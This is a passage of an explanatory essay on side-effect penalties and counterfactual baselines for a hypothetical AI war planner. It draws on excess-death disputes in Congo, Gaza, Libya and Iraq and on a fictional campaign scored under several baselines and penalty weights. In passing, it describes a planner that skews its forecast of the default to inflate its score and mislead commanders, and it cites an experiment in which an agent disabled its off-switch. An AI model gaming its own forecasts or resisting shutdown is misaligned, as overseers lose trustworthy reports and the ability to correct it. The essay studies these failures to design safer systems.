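Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally. A planner could not give an enemy army equal weight, because it is supposed to reduce that army's power. Equal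 weights make more sense for civilians and relief workers.

The bystanders in these experiments followed a fixed rule and never adapted to the assistant. The study therefore shows that harm to others can arise without any strategic behaviour, but it doesn't test what happens when the other party learns and retaliates.

Allies create another problem if each has its own planner. Suppose two allied armies are each about to cross a river, and the enemy will shoot 300 villagers if either of them does. If each planner expects the other army to cross, neither loses any points for the deaths, as with the two planners shelling the same street. If the enemy will shoot the villagers only when both armies cross, each planner loses points for all 300 deaths, and both armies may stay put when one could have crossed without the villagers being shot. The allies could avoid both errors by scoring their plans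 together, but they would first have to share those plans and agree on a forecast of the enemy's reaction.

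## Whether anyone can know what would have happened

Almost every baseline requires a forecast of something nobody will observe, such as what would have happened to the besieged town if the planner had never run or if the staff had used their own plan. Researchers who study past wars also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They have large advantages over a planner, because the fighting has usually stopped, they can interview villagers, and they have years to check one another's work. For some wars, their estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more.

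### Congo and the normal death rate

Between 2000 and 2007 the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran five surveys of deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. After the last one, *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues) estimated that 5.4 million more people had died between August 1998 and April 2007 than would have died at a normal rate. Most died of malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malnutrition, which the war made deadlier by disrupting health services and food supplies.

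For the last survey, interviewers visited 14,000 households and asked who had died in the previous 16 months or so. They found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month. The average for sub-Saharan Africa was 1.4, and the country had about 59.9 million people, so:

excess deaths = (2.2 − 1.4) ÷ 1,000 × 59.9 million × 16 months = about 767,000

Coghlan and colleagues did the sum region by region and got 727,000. The table repeats the national version with other normal rates.

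| Assumed normal rate (deaths per 1,000 a month) | Where the rate comes from | Excess deaths in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's figure for Congo before the war | 958,000 |
| 1.4 | Sub-Saharan average | 767,000 |
| 2.0 | Western Congo in 2002 | 192,000 |
| 2.2 | The survey's own result | 0 |

Every row has about 2.1 million deaths. Changing the assumed rate by 0.1 changes the number of those deaths attributed to the war by almost 100,000.

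The *Human Security Report*, from a research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, raised the normal death rate from about 1.5 to 2.0. The group discounted the IRC's first two surveys altogether because it considered their samples unrepresentative. The last three surveys implied about 2.8 million excess deaths. With the higher rate, the group thought the true number could be as low as 900,000, its director, Andrew Mack, said at the report's launch (United Nations, *Press Conference to Launch Report on ‘Shrinking Costs of War’*, 2010).

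Duck of Minerva's *Rethinking War Deaths in the Congo* (2010) sets out the argument for the higher rate. In 2002 the IRC's interviewers recorded no violent deaths in western Congo, yet the death rate there was 2.0. Congo also ranked at or near the bottom of every development indicator for the region, so an average African death rate was probably too low for it even in peacetime. The group later imagined that the national rate would average 2.0 over the next ten years. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report*, the toll would then be 5.8 million, but a baseline of 2.0 would reduce the excess to zero.

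Coghlan and colleagues defend their rate as cautious because the reported pre-war rate was only 1.2. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in the Congo wars?* adds that the war had probably affected the west too. Kinshasa had extreme inflation and unrest, and hundreds of thousands of people moved from the countryside to western cities. If the war raised the western death rate, subtracting 2.0 leaves out some of the deaths it caused.

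That is a good objection to 2.0, but it doesn't establish 1.2 or 1.5, because the peacetime records are poor. Congo's last census was in 1984, and sources disagree about the rate it found. Congo Research Group gives 1.3, while Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998‐2004*, put it close to 1.6 and doubt that it fell during the economic collapse that followed.

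Kapend and colleagues projected the population forward from that census twice. One projection used death rates from surveys taken in 1995, 2001 and 2007. The other assumed no war, with death rates changing in a straight line from their 1984 level to their 2007 level. The projections differed by 1.04 million to 1.93 million deaths, depending on the assumptions. The no-war projection still ends with death rates measured just after the war, so it may include some of the war's damage. Two Belgian demographers had earlier used voter registrations to estimate about 200,000 deaths, but Kapend and colleagues could not obtain the data to check this.

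Some of the disagreement is about how many people actually died. In *18.7 Million Annihilated Says Leading Expert in Peer–Reviewed Journal*, Spagat (2013) compares the IRC's results with two other surveys, in which child mortality fell gradually during the years when the IRC reported a jump. Better wartime records could settle that part of the dispute, but not how many people would have died had there been peace.

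The economist Michael Spagat, who gave that talk, calls all estimates of excess deaths "rather speculative" in *Estimating the Human Costs of War*. For example, a drought could start a war and also kill people directly, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the drought deaths to the war. He reports that the *Human Security Report* estimated about 860,000 excess deaths from May 2001 to April 2007, with a 95 percent interval from −550,000 to 2.4 million. A negative number would mean that fewer people died than would have died without the war.

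### Counting violent deaths in Gaza

Counting violent deaths doesn't require an estimate of the normal death rate. In Congo, such a count would have missed nearly all of the deaths, because violence caused only 0.4 percent of those in the last survey, or about 8,000 of the 2.1 million. But in Gaza, most of the deaths were violent.

For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026), Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked one person in each household to list everyone who lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and say what had happened to each of them. The lists covered 9,729 people, and 97 percent of the households approached took part. The interviewers could work in only two of Gaza's five governorates, so they interviewed displaced families to represent the other three.

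| Deaths from 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Non-violent | 16,300 | 12,300–20,200 |
| Non-violent, above pre-war projections | 8,540 | 4,540–12,500 |

Only the last row depends on a counterfactual. To calculate it, Spagat and colleagues subtracted 7,716 deaths, the number that U.S. Census Bureau projections implied for the period. They treated that number as exact, so the interval in the last row is about as wide as the one above it. They acknowledge that their intervals leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

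This hardly affects the total. Suppose the projection should have been a third higher, the same proportional change the *Human Security Report* made for Congo. The non-violent excess would fall from 8,540 to about 5,970, but the total, which includes violent deaths, would fall by only 3 percent, from about 83,700 to 81,200. In Congo the same change removed more than two-thirds of the estimate for the last three surveys.

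The count has other weaknesses. The interviewers could not include households in which everyone had died, and Spagat and colleagues treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Higher death rates in the areas the teams could not reach could raise the estimates by 7 to 27 percent, under scenarios that Spagat and colleagues consider plausible. Surveys of violent deaths can also be badly wrong. For almost the same period of the Iraq war, one survey estimated 601,000 violent deaths and another 151,000. A professional association later censured the first survey's lead researcher for refusing to disclose how the team had done its work.

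A planner with good records could probably count violent deaths to within 10 or 20 percent, but its baseline is seldom peace. If it compares its plan with the staff's plan, people die violently under both, and no survey can count the deaths that would have happened under the plan the army didn't use. For the same reason, the Gaza figures can't show how many of the dead would have lived under a different military strategy.

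### Libya and the threat to Benghazi

In March 2011 the forces of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, which he had threatened to overrun. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a coalition led by NATO attacked from the air. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the intervention multiplied the war's death toll by seven to ten, while its defenders say it prevented a massacre.

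Kuperman's result depends on the assumption that Gaddafi was about to win and that most of the killing would then have stopped. The intervention's defenders assume that the killing would have started when his troops entered the city. New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the intervention more preventive than reactive, because no massacre large enough to justify it had yet happened. The defenders therefore have to predict what Gaddafi would have done.

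Suppose the war killed 8,000 people, and a quick government victory without a massacre would have limited the total to 1,000. Both numbers are only for illustration, but they give a ratio within Kuperman's range. The intervention then cost 7,000 lives unless it prevented something worse. It saves lives on average if:

chance of a massacre × number of people it would kill > 7,000

| Deaths in the massacre | Chance needed for the intervention to save lives on average |
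|---|---|
| 7,000 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

Two people who agree on every recorded death can reach opposite verdicts if one puts the chance of 20,000 deaths at 10 percent and the other at 50 percent.

In *Is It Possible to Meet ‘The Responsibility to Protect’?* (The Washington Post, 2014), Roland Paris, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, explains why such disputes persist. The main evidence that an intervention succeeded is "a non-event", an atrocity that did not happen, so its defenders have to ask the public to imagine that atrocity, but everyone can see the destruction the intervention causes. Paris calls these the counterfactual problem and the conspicuous harm problem, and concludes that it is virtually impossible to show that an intervention of this kind achieved its main aim.

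Evidence can still make the prediction of a massacre more or less credible. Investigators can study how an army behaved in towns it had already retaken, what orders its officers received and whether they had carried out earlier threats. Kuperman uses such evidence to argue that Gaddafi's forces were not slaughtering civilians indiscriminately. But past conduct is an imperfect guide to what troops would do in the last rebel stronghold, and none of this evidence establishes a probability of a massacre that everyone would have to accept.

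The two sides are also partly judging different decisions. Paris notes that after removing the immediate threat to Benghazi, the coalition in effect became the rebels' air force and helped them destroy the regime. Stopping the advance could have prevented a massacre even if the months of air support that followed multiplied the deaths. A planner that compares the whole campaign with never intervening would combine the effects of both decisions. If it made a new comparison once Benghazi was safe, it could weigh further air support against stopping there, but it would need another forecast.

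### Small changes and perfect forecasts

Suppose the planner delays a bread delivery in the besieged town by ten minutes. People queue at a different time, so different people are in the street when the shells land. Forty residents die that day either way, but 35 of those who die after the delay would have lived if the bread had come on time. The effects then spread, because the survivors meet different people, fall ill at different times and take different roads out of town.

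If the penalty counts total deaths, the delay incurs no penalty. If it compares what happens to each person, and the planner can trace all of this, the delay is penalized for 35 deaths. Few people would say that the planner had harmed 35 residents by moving a bread delivery, since nobody could have known whom the delay would put in danger. The designer could avoid this by comparing each resident's risk of dying under the two delivery times, as estimated beforehand. If no resident's risk differed, the penalty would be zero.

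Armstrong and Levinstein's formula for a low-impact AI also compares chances. Suppose a convoy can leave at six or seven, and the planner gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a certain day next year in both cases. The gap is zero, so the departure time has no measured effect on the weather. But weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they change the whole pattern. A planner with perfect foresight may therefore see that it rains if the convoy leaves at six and stays dry if it leaves at seven. The chances are then 100 percent and zero, the largest possible gap.

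With the same penalty, a better forecaster finds larger side effects in trivial choices. Because it would find them for every action, the penalty would no longer distinguish moving a convoy from shelling a hospital. Ordinary forecasters cannot predict most of these effects, so the penalty they calculate leaves them out.

A designer can instead list what matters, such as deaths, the hospital's power and the town's water. That leaves out the rain, but the designer cannot get the list from a forecast. A plan that moves the danger from a rich district to a poor one has no side effects if the list contains only total deaths, but a large one if it contains deaths by district. Someone also has to decide how far ahead to look. In the Chorzów case the judges refused to compensate losses they considered contingent and indeterminate. With perfect foresight, no loss would have been indeterminate, and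 the judges would have needed another reason to exclude some of them.

### When the planner forecasts its own baseline

Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister during the invasion of Iraq, later defended the invasion to a public inquiry by comparing child mortality before and after it. He said that 130 of every 1,000 Iraqi children had been dying before the age of five in the years before the war, that the figure had since fallen to 40, and that about 50,000 young people were alive as a result. Spagat points out that three later surveys failed to confirm the high pre-war rate. He adds that if the rate had been right, the number of lives saved would have been in the hundreds of thousands.

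The high rate came from a survey done while Iraq was under economic sanctions. Spagat cites the demographer Tim Dyson, who argues that Iraq's government probably manipulated the data. The inflated number made the sanctions look deadlier and, after the invasion, made the war look better. Blair didn't have to invent a figure, because a published one already made the alternative to war look terrible. The containment forecast by Davis and colleagues also depended on how many Iraqis had been dying before the invasion, which was uncertain.

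A planner that forecasts its own baseline has a similar opportunity every time it scores a plan. In the besieged town, the artillery plan leads to 1,040 deaths, and the baseline, the staff's seven-day plan, leads to 300, so a penalty on deaths above the baseline came to 740 for the artillery plan.

Suppose the planner instead forecasts that the shelling will kill 164 people a day, not 40. The artillery plan, which ends the shelling after one day, now leads to 1,164 deaths. The staff's plan leads to 7 × 164 + 20 = 1,168, so the penalty disappears. The planner could get the same result by keeping the forecast of 40 deaths a day but predicting that the staff would need 26 days to open the road.

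If designers train the planner to achieve high scores, and its own forecasts help determine those scores, training will favour versions that predict the worst outcomes under the default, even if the planner does not intend to deceive anyone.

Experience may not correct the error. When headquarters carries out a plan, it can compare the plan's result with the forecast, but it never learns what the default would have led to. It sees the default's result only when it rejects the plan, and it will mostly reject plans when the planner has forecast that the default will turn out fairly well. The most pessimistic forecasts of the default are therefore the least likely to be tested.

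How a planner can gain by skewing its forecast of the baseline depends on the penalty. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, the planner does best by forecasting a baseline that closely resembles its own plan. Even where the baseline doesn't affect the ranking of plans, exaggerating the deaths in it makes every plan look better by comparison, which could persuade a commander to attack when waiting would be safer.

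### Separate forecasters and ranges

Designers could have a separate program or team make the forecast, one that never sees the planner's score and is rewarded only for accuracy. This would remove the planner's direct incentive to exaggerate. Fixing the default in advance, as Chen proposes, wouldn't remove that incentive, because the planner could still misstate what the default would lead to.

The separate forecaster should predict the results of both the plan and the default. Suppose it expects 60 deaths a day from shelling while the planner expects 40. The staff's plan then appears to result in 7 × 60 + 20 = 440 deaths instead of 300, and part of the difference from the artillery plan comes from this disagreement. Using one forecaster for both avoids the problem. The forecaster also needs its own access to intelligence, since a planner that selects or summarises the reports could still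 influence the result.

Separation does less to counter the interests of the people who make the forecast. Staff officers who want an operation approved may exaggerate the danger of waiting. Humanitarian estimates can have large consequences too. Mack praised the IRC for pressing governments to do more in Congo and said that U.S. aid had increased about 26-fold after its first report. People with other interests therefore need to check such estimates, although the increase in aid doesn't show that the IRC skewed its figures.

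Separation also can't supply missing knowledge. A second team that assumed the sub-Saharan death rate for Congo would have made the same error as the IRC, if it was an error. Two programs trained on the same past campaigns may misjudge a new enemy in the same way, and their agreement could give a commander false confidence.

Kapend and colleagues recommend publishing a range of plausible estimates instead of a single best one. A range can show a planner whether uncertainty about the baseline affects the decision. Suppose the forecasters think the staff would need between 5 and 14 days to open the road. At 40 deaths a day, plus the 20 civilians the staff's plan kills, the baseline is between 220 and 580 deaths. The artillery plan's penalty is then between 460 and 820, so the plan does badly on any forecast in the range. The assault through the suburb, with 130 deaths in all, has no penalty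 at either end. If the staff might fail to open the road at all, the baseline could reach 1,220 deaths, and the artillery plan's penalty could be anywhere from zero to 820. The commander would then know that the verdict on the artillery plan depends on whether the staff's plan would work.

A range can still be too narrow. Kapend and colleagues' range excludes both the Belgian study's estimate of 200,000 deaths and the IRC's estimate of 5.4 million, and the Gaza intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the projection. A planner that supplied its own range could also exaggerate the upper end.

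A planner also needs a rule for acting on a range of forecasts. It could judge every plan against the mildest forecast of the default, the one with the fewest deaths, so that it would gain nothing by adding gloomier ones. In the Libyan example, that forecast has 1,000 deaths and no massacre, so the intervention would count as a net loss even if a massacre was 90 percent likely. Judging plans against the average forecast would account for that probability, but someone would have to estimate it, and the intervention would remove the chance to check the estimate. Judging them against the gloomiest forecast would let the planner justify almost any attack by imagining a large enough massacre.

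## One campaign scored against every baseline

This campaign and its numbers are fictional. A planner has to choose how to drive a besieging army out of a province over the coming year. Plan A is fast, leads to 5,000 civilian deaths and earns 10,000 points for the task. Plan B is slower, leads to 3,500 civilian deaths and earns 9,500 points. The points cover only the military aim, not the lives saved. With λ at 1, the penalty subtracts one point for each death it counts.

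Headquarters also has forecasts for four other courses of events, all of them accurate:

| What happens instead | Civilian deaths in the year |
|---|---|
| There was never a war | 0 |
| Both sides accept a ceasefire that is on offer | 3,000 |
| The staff carry out their existing plan | 6,000 |
| The forces stand idle | 9,000 |

Apart from A and B, the planner can choose only the ceasefire or standing idle, and neither earns task points. People still die during the ceasefire, for instance from mines and untreated illness. Standing idle is impermissible because the army has a duty to protect the province.

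### Why a fixed baseline cancels

The simplest penalty subtracts the baseline's deaths from the plan's, and it can be negative:

score = task value − λ × (deaths under the plan − deaths under the baseline)

| Baseline | Score of Plan A | Score of Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war (0) | 5,000 | 6,000 | B |
| Ceasefire (3,000) | 8,000 | 9,000 | B |
| Staff plan (6,000) | 11,000 | 12,000 | B |
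| Forces idle (9,000) | 14,000 | 15,000 | B |

B wins by 1,000 points every time. To see why, write V for a plan's task value, D for its deaths and b for the baseline's deaths:

score of A − score of B
= [V(A) − λ(D(A) − b)] − [V(B) − λ(D(B) − b)]
= [V(A) − V(B)] − λ[D(A) − D(B)]

The baseline adds λb to both scores, so it cancels in the difference, which is 500 − 1,500 = −1,000. Turner and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs, where adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

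A designer who only wants to rank plans this way doesn't need to know how many people would die if the forces stayed idle. If one analyst expects 9,000 deaths in that case and another expects 20,000, both still choose B as long as they agree on the deaths under A and B.

The proof requires the baseline to be the same for every plan, so the proof fails if the planner can forecast a worse default for one plan than for another. The stepwise baseline meets this requirement within a single decision, but by the next decision it depends on what the planner has already done.

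This penalty also loses the inaction baseline's main advantage. It amounts to a one-point penalty for every death anywhere, whoever causes it, so the planner again has a reason to send its depot guards to the distant valley. With the inaction baseline, saving the villagers earns a bonus instead of avoiding a penalty, but the incentive is the same.

The baseline still matters to a commander who asks whether Plan B is acceptable at all. B leads to 2,500 fewer deaths than the staff plan and 500 more than the ceasefire. Under the standard of Marklund and colleagues, the commander would compare B with what would happen if the planner were never deployed. If the staff would then carry out their own plan, both A and B are improvements, though both lead to more deaths than the ceasefire.

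### How the deviation measure changes the choice

A designer may not want a planner to earn points by saving lives, since it could use them to pay for harm elsewhere. The penalty can instead count only deaths above the baseline, or changes in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues call these the truncated and the absolute difference. They give the following scores:

| Baseline | Only extra deaths count: A / B | Choice | Changes in either direction count: A / B | Choice |
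|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war (0) | 5,000 / 6,000 | B | 5,000 / 6,000 | B |
| Ceasefire (3,000) | 8,000 / 9,000 | B | 8,000 / 9,000 | B |
| Staff plan (6,000) | 10,000 / 9,500 | A | 9,000 / 7,000 | A |
| Forces idle (9,000) | 10,000 / 9,500 | A | 6,000 / 4,000 | A |

When only extra deaths count, neither plan incurs a penalty against the staff plan or the idle forces, because both plans lead to fewer deaths than either baseline. The planner then compares task values alone and accepts 1,500 more deaths for 500 points. Raising λ doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

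The choice switches from B to A when the baseline rises above 4,500 deaths. At 4,500, A loses 500 points and B loses none, so both score 9,500. The staff plan's forecast and the ceasefire's are each 1,500 deaths from that threshold, so either would have to be wrong by more than 1,500 to change the result.

Ruling out the idle baseline as impermissible doesn't change the choice either. If the staff plan is permissible, it is the least beneficial permitted alternative, so Hurka would use it as the baseline, and A still wins. B wins only if the designer uses the ceasefire, the better of the two permitted alternatives. People who agree that the army must not stand idle can therefore still disagree about whether to choose A or B.

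When the penalty counts changes in either direction, A's lead over B with the idle baseline grows from 500 points to 2,000. Compared with standing idle, A saves 4,000 people and loses 4,000 points for it, while B saves 5,500 and loses 5,500. Raising λ makes this worse, because A's lead is 500 + 1,500λ, which reaches 3,500 points at λ = 2.

Penalizing changes in both directions still helps prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, an agent disabled its off-switch only if the penalty ignored gains. A designer could therefore penalize only increases in civilian deaths but both gains and losses in the planner's own abilities.

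*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes these experiments, describes the deviation measure as a filter for the baseline's properties. A suitable measure can suppress some of the bad incentives a baseline creates, but no choice of baseline can make up for a poor measure.

The measure also has to count the right thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A high λ shuts the plant down, but the plant may still release poison if λ is lower. Scoring Plans A and B by deaths has the same problem, because it leaves out injuries, destroyed homes and the hospital's power supply.

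### A limit when people have already died

Now add a limit of 8,000 civilian deaths for the whole war, 4,000 of which have already occurred.

| | Deaths still to come | Total for the war | Cumulative limit | Forward-looking limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5,000 | 9,000 | Barred | Allowed |
| Plan B | 3,500 | 7,500 | Allowed | Allowed |

The cumulative limit leaves room for 4,000 more deaths, which rules out A. The forward-looking limit applies the full 8,000 to future deaths and allows both plans, so the choice depends on the penalty. If the penalty counts only deaths above the idle baseline, the planner chooses A, and the war ends with 1,000 more deaths than anyone originally thought the war's aim could justify.

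On the intermediate views, Uzan's formula gives an allowance of 8,000 minus 4,000 times the weight of a past death. A is therefore allowed if that weight is 75 percent or less, and B at any weight up to 100 percent.

B's forecast is only 500 deaths below the cumulative limit. If the plan causes over 14 percent more deaths than forecast, it will exceed the limit partway through the year. Headquarters would then have to decide whether to stop an operation that may be close to success.

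### Dividing the deaths by cause

A penalty on the harm that the planner's side causes needs to know who kills whom. The deaths under each plan divide as follows:

| Cause of death | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's side's own fire | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Enemy reprisals against the plan | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Causes that would kill the same people anyway | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,500 |

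The penalty leaves out the last cause and gives reprisals a weight, w. With λ at 1:

score of A = 10,000 − 1,500 − 2,000w = 8,500 − 2,000w

score of B = 9,500 − 1,000 − 1,000w = 8,500 − 1,000w

| Weight of a reprisal death (w) | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 8,000 | B |
| 1 | 6,500 | 7,500 | B |

If reprisal deaths have no weight, the plans tie, because A's 500 extra deaths from its own fire offset its 500 extra task points. Any positive weight makes B the better plan, so people who disagree about whether a reprisal death should count half or in full can still agree on B.

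This agreement depends on the forecast that A provokes more reprisals. If both plans provoked 1,000 deaths, they would tie at every weight. If the slower plan provoked 2,500 deaths because it gave the enemy more time for reprisals, A would score better at any positive weight.

The tie also depends on λ. B wins whenever λ is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + 2w), which is 1 if reprisals have no weight, a half at half weight and a third at full weight. A designer who ignores reprisals can still get B by setting λ at 1.1, but the planner would then choose B only because B's own fire kills fewer people.

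### Choosing λ by hand

With the simple penalty that subtracts the baseline's deaths, different values of λ lead to these choices:

| λ | Choice | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Plan A | 5,000 |
| Between 1/3 and 19 | Plan B | 3,500 |
| Above 19 | Ceasefire | 3,000 |

The first threshold is A's 500 extra points divided by its 1,500 extra deaths. The second is B's 9,500 extra points relative to the ceasefire divided by its 500 extra deaths. A λ above 19 is too high only for someone who thinks the military aim justifies those 500 deaths.

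A high λ is much more dangerous if the penalty counts changes in either direction from the idle baseline. Plan A scores 10,000 − 4,000λ and standing idle scores zero, so a designer who raises λ above 2.5 for safety gets a planner that stands idle while 9,000 people die, the most deaths under any available option.

Turner and colleagues saw a harmless version of this in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal earned one point and ended the run, after which the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1 and the total score was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. In one of the tests, side effects returned when λ was low.

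λ also depends on the units. If headquarters scored Plan A at 100 points and Plan B at 95 but kept λ at 1, the effect would be the same as raising λ to 100 on the original scale, and the planner would choose the ceasefire. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward by a number leaves the best policy unchanged only if the designer multiplies λ by the same number. Here, the designer would have to reduce λ to 0.01.

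They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be narrow and that a fixed step can jump over it. For example, a designer who starts at 100 and lowers λ in steps of 25 would get a ceasefire at 100, 75, 50 and 25, then Plan A at zero, without seeing Plan B. Halving λ each time would reach Plan B at 12.5, but a designer doesn't know in advance which steps will work.

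For each penalty in each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, trained the agent over 10,000 runs, and kept the weight that did best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. An army could do this in a simulator, but only if the simulated enemy behaved like the real one.

A designer can also derive λ from a limit on harm. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight at which an agent penalized for harm behaves like one with a fixed limit on it. The cumulative limit allows 4,000 more deaths. A planner that maximizes task value within that limit chooses Plan B, as does a planner that uses any λ between 1/3 and 19. People may find it easier to debate a number of deaths than a penalty per death.

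### Calibrating λ from results

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch. Users know what level of risk they will accept, but with most algorithms they must set something else, such as a penalty weight, by trial and error. The paper's method starts with an old policy known to be safe, records how often its actions break a rule, and calculates how far a new policy may depart from it. The main control is a cap on how many times as likely an action may be under the new policy as under the old one. With a cap of 3, a planner could choose artillery in up to roughly 6 percent of situations if the staff had chosen it in 2 percent.

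The method keeps the expected rate of violations below the user's limit without tuning λ. In one test, on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved results, because the program wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. But the method needs a safe policy to start from, and the fictional staff plan leads to 6,000 deaths, so staying close to it would not make a planner safe. The method also assumes that the world will respond to actions as it did before, which is false when an enemy adapts.

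Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is working:

new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target rate)

The loss is 1 if the last action was unacceptable and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 10 percent, each unacceptable action raises λ by 0.27 and each acceptable action lowers it by 0.03, so nine acceptable actions cancel out one unacceptable action. In a test with 300 software repairs, the agent chose an unacceptable repair 9.7 percent of the time at this target, compared with 55 percent without a penalty. It also solved fewer problems, 15.3 percent instead of 29 percent.

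They then tried four ways of choosing the baseline action. After λ had adapted to each, the failure rate stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 percent. The choice of baseline can still matter here, because their guarantee assumes that the baseline action does no harm and that every other action has a positive penalty. The idle baseline violates the first assumption, because 9,000 people die. If only extra deaths count, it also violates the second, because both plans have a penalty of zero. λ could then rise after every failure without changing the planner's choice.

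The guarantee also takes many decisions to become useful. After n decisions, the failure rate can exceed the target by at most:

[(λ at which the agent always chooses the baseline − starting λ) ÷ step size + 1] ÷ n

With the ceasefire as the baseline, the first number is 19. If headquarters faced the same choice repeatedly, starting at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.3, the formula would allow a failure rate 64 percentage points above the target after 100 decisions. Getting within one point would take more than 6,400 decisions. Starting at λ = 19 reduces the allowed excess to one point after 100 decisions, but the planner would begin by choosing the ceasefire every time. An army that levels one city in a thousand decisions could also meet a target of 1 percent, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

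Late reports are also a problem because they delay the penalty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a common rule for adjusting λ. For a fixed policy, this rule keeps the penalty at zero until average costs exceed the limit, then switches it on. If cholera deaths were reported two months late, a planner could go on giving the same orders for those two months. The paper proposes a rule that responds gradually instead. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) similarly favours raising λ as total costs approach the limit, and warns that very large values can make learning unstable.

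A planner built on a language model may also weigh harms in ways that no designer chose. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much task reward such models will give up to avoid killing animals. When avoiding animals reduced the reward, every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Before setting λ, an army could run a similar test in which sparing civilians reduces the planner's reward by the same amount in every district. If the planner spared civilians more often in some districts than in others, using one λ would not ensure equal treatment in practice.

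### The baselines side by side

Designers can examine a plan against several baselines. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) advises its analysts to do this when there is more than one reasonable way to describe the world without a proposed regulation. For example, if they don't know how many firms obey the existing rules, they may need one baseline with full compliance and another with partial compliance. A commander who compared baselines this way in the fictional campaign could see that the choice between A and B depends on whether the ceasefire counts as the alternative.

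The stepwise baseline gives the same first choice as the idle baseline if "doing nothing" means that the forces stop. The two differ later, when deaths that the planner has already set in motion become part of the stepwise baseline. Flo, summarising Krakovna's work for the Alignment Newsletter, mentions a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, which is to use the inaction baseline but restart it from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. If the planner earned its points town by town, deaths it had set in motion would count towards the penalty until it relieved the next town, when any still to come would drop out. It would also have no reason to hand back the previous town.

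The table gives the choice at λ = 1 for each baseline, and for a penalty on the harm the planner causes.

| Baseline | Only extra deaths count | Changes in either direction count | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | B | B | The planner loses points for everyone's violence and has a reason to interfere far from its task |
| Forces idle | A | A, by a wider margin | A disastrous default hides smaller harms, and the planner can lose points for saving lives |
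| Staff plan | A | A, by a wider margin | A careless or brutal staff gives its planner more room to kill |
| Ceasefire, as the permissible alternative | B | B | People must agree that the alternative is permissible and would work |
| Stepwise, first decision | A | A, by a wider margin | Once the planner has set a harm in motion, it has no reason to prevent it |
| None between plans; only harm the planner causes | Tie if reprisals have no weight, otherwise B | Does not apply | Someone must decide which causal paths count and how much weight reprisals have |
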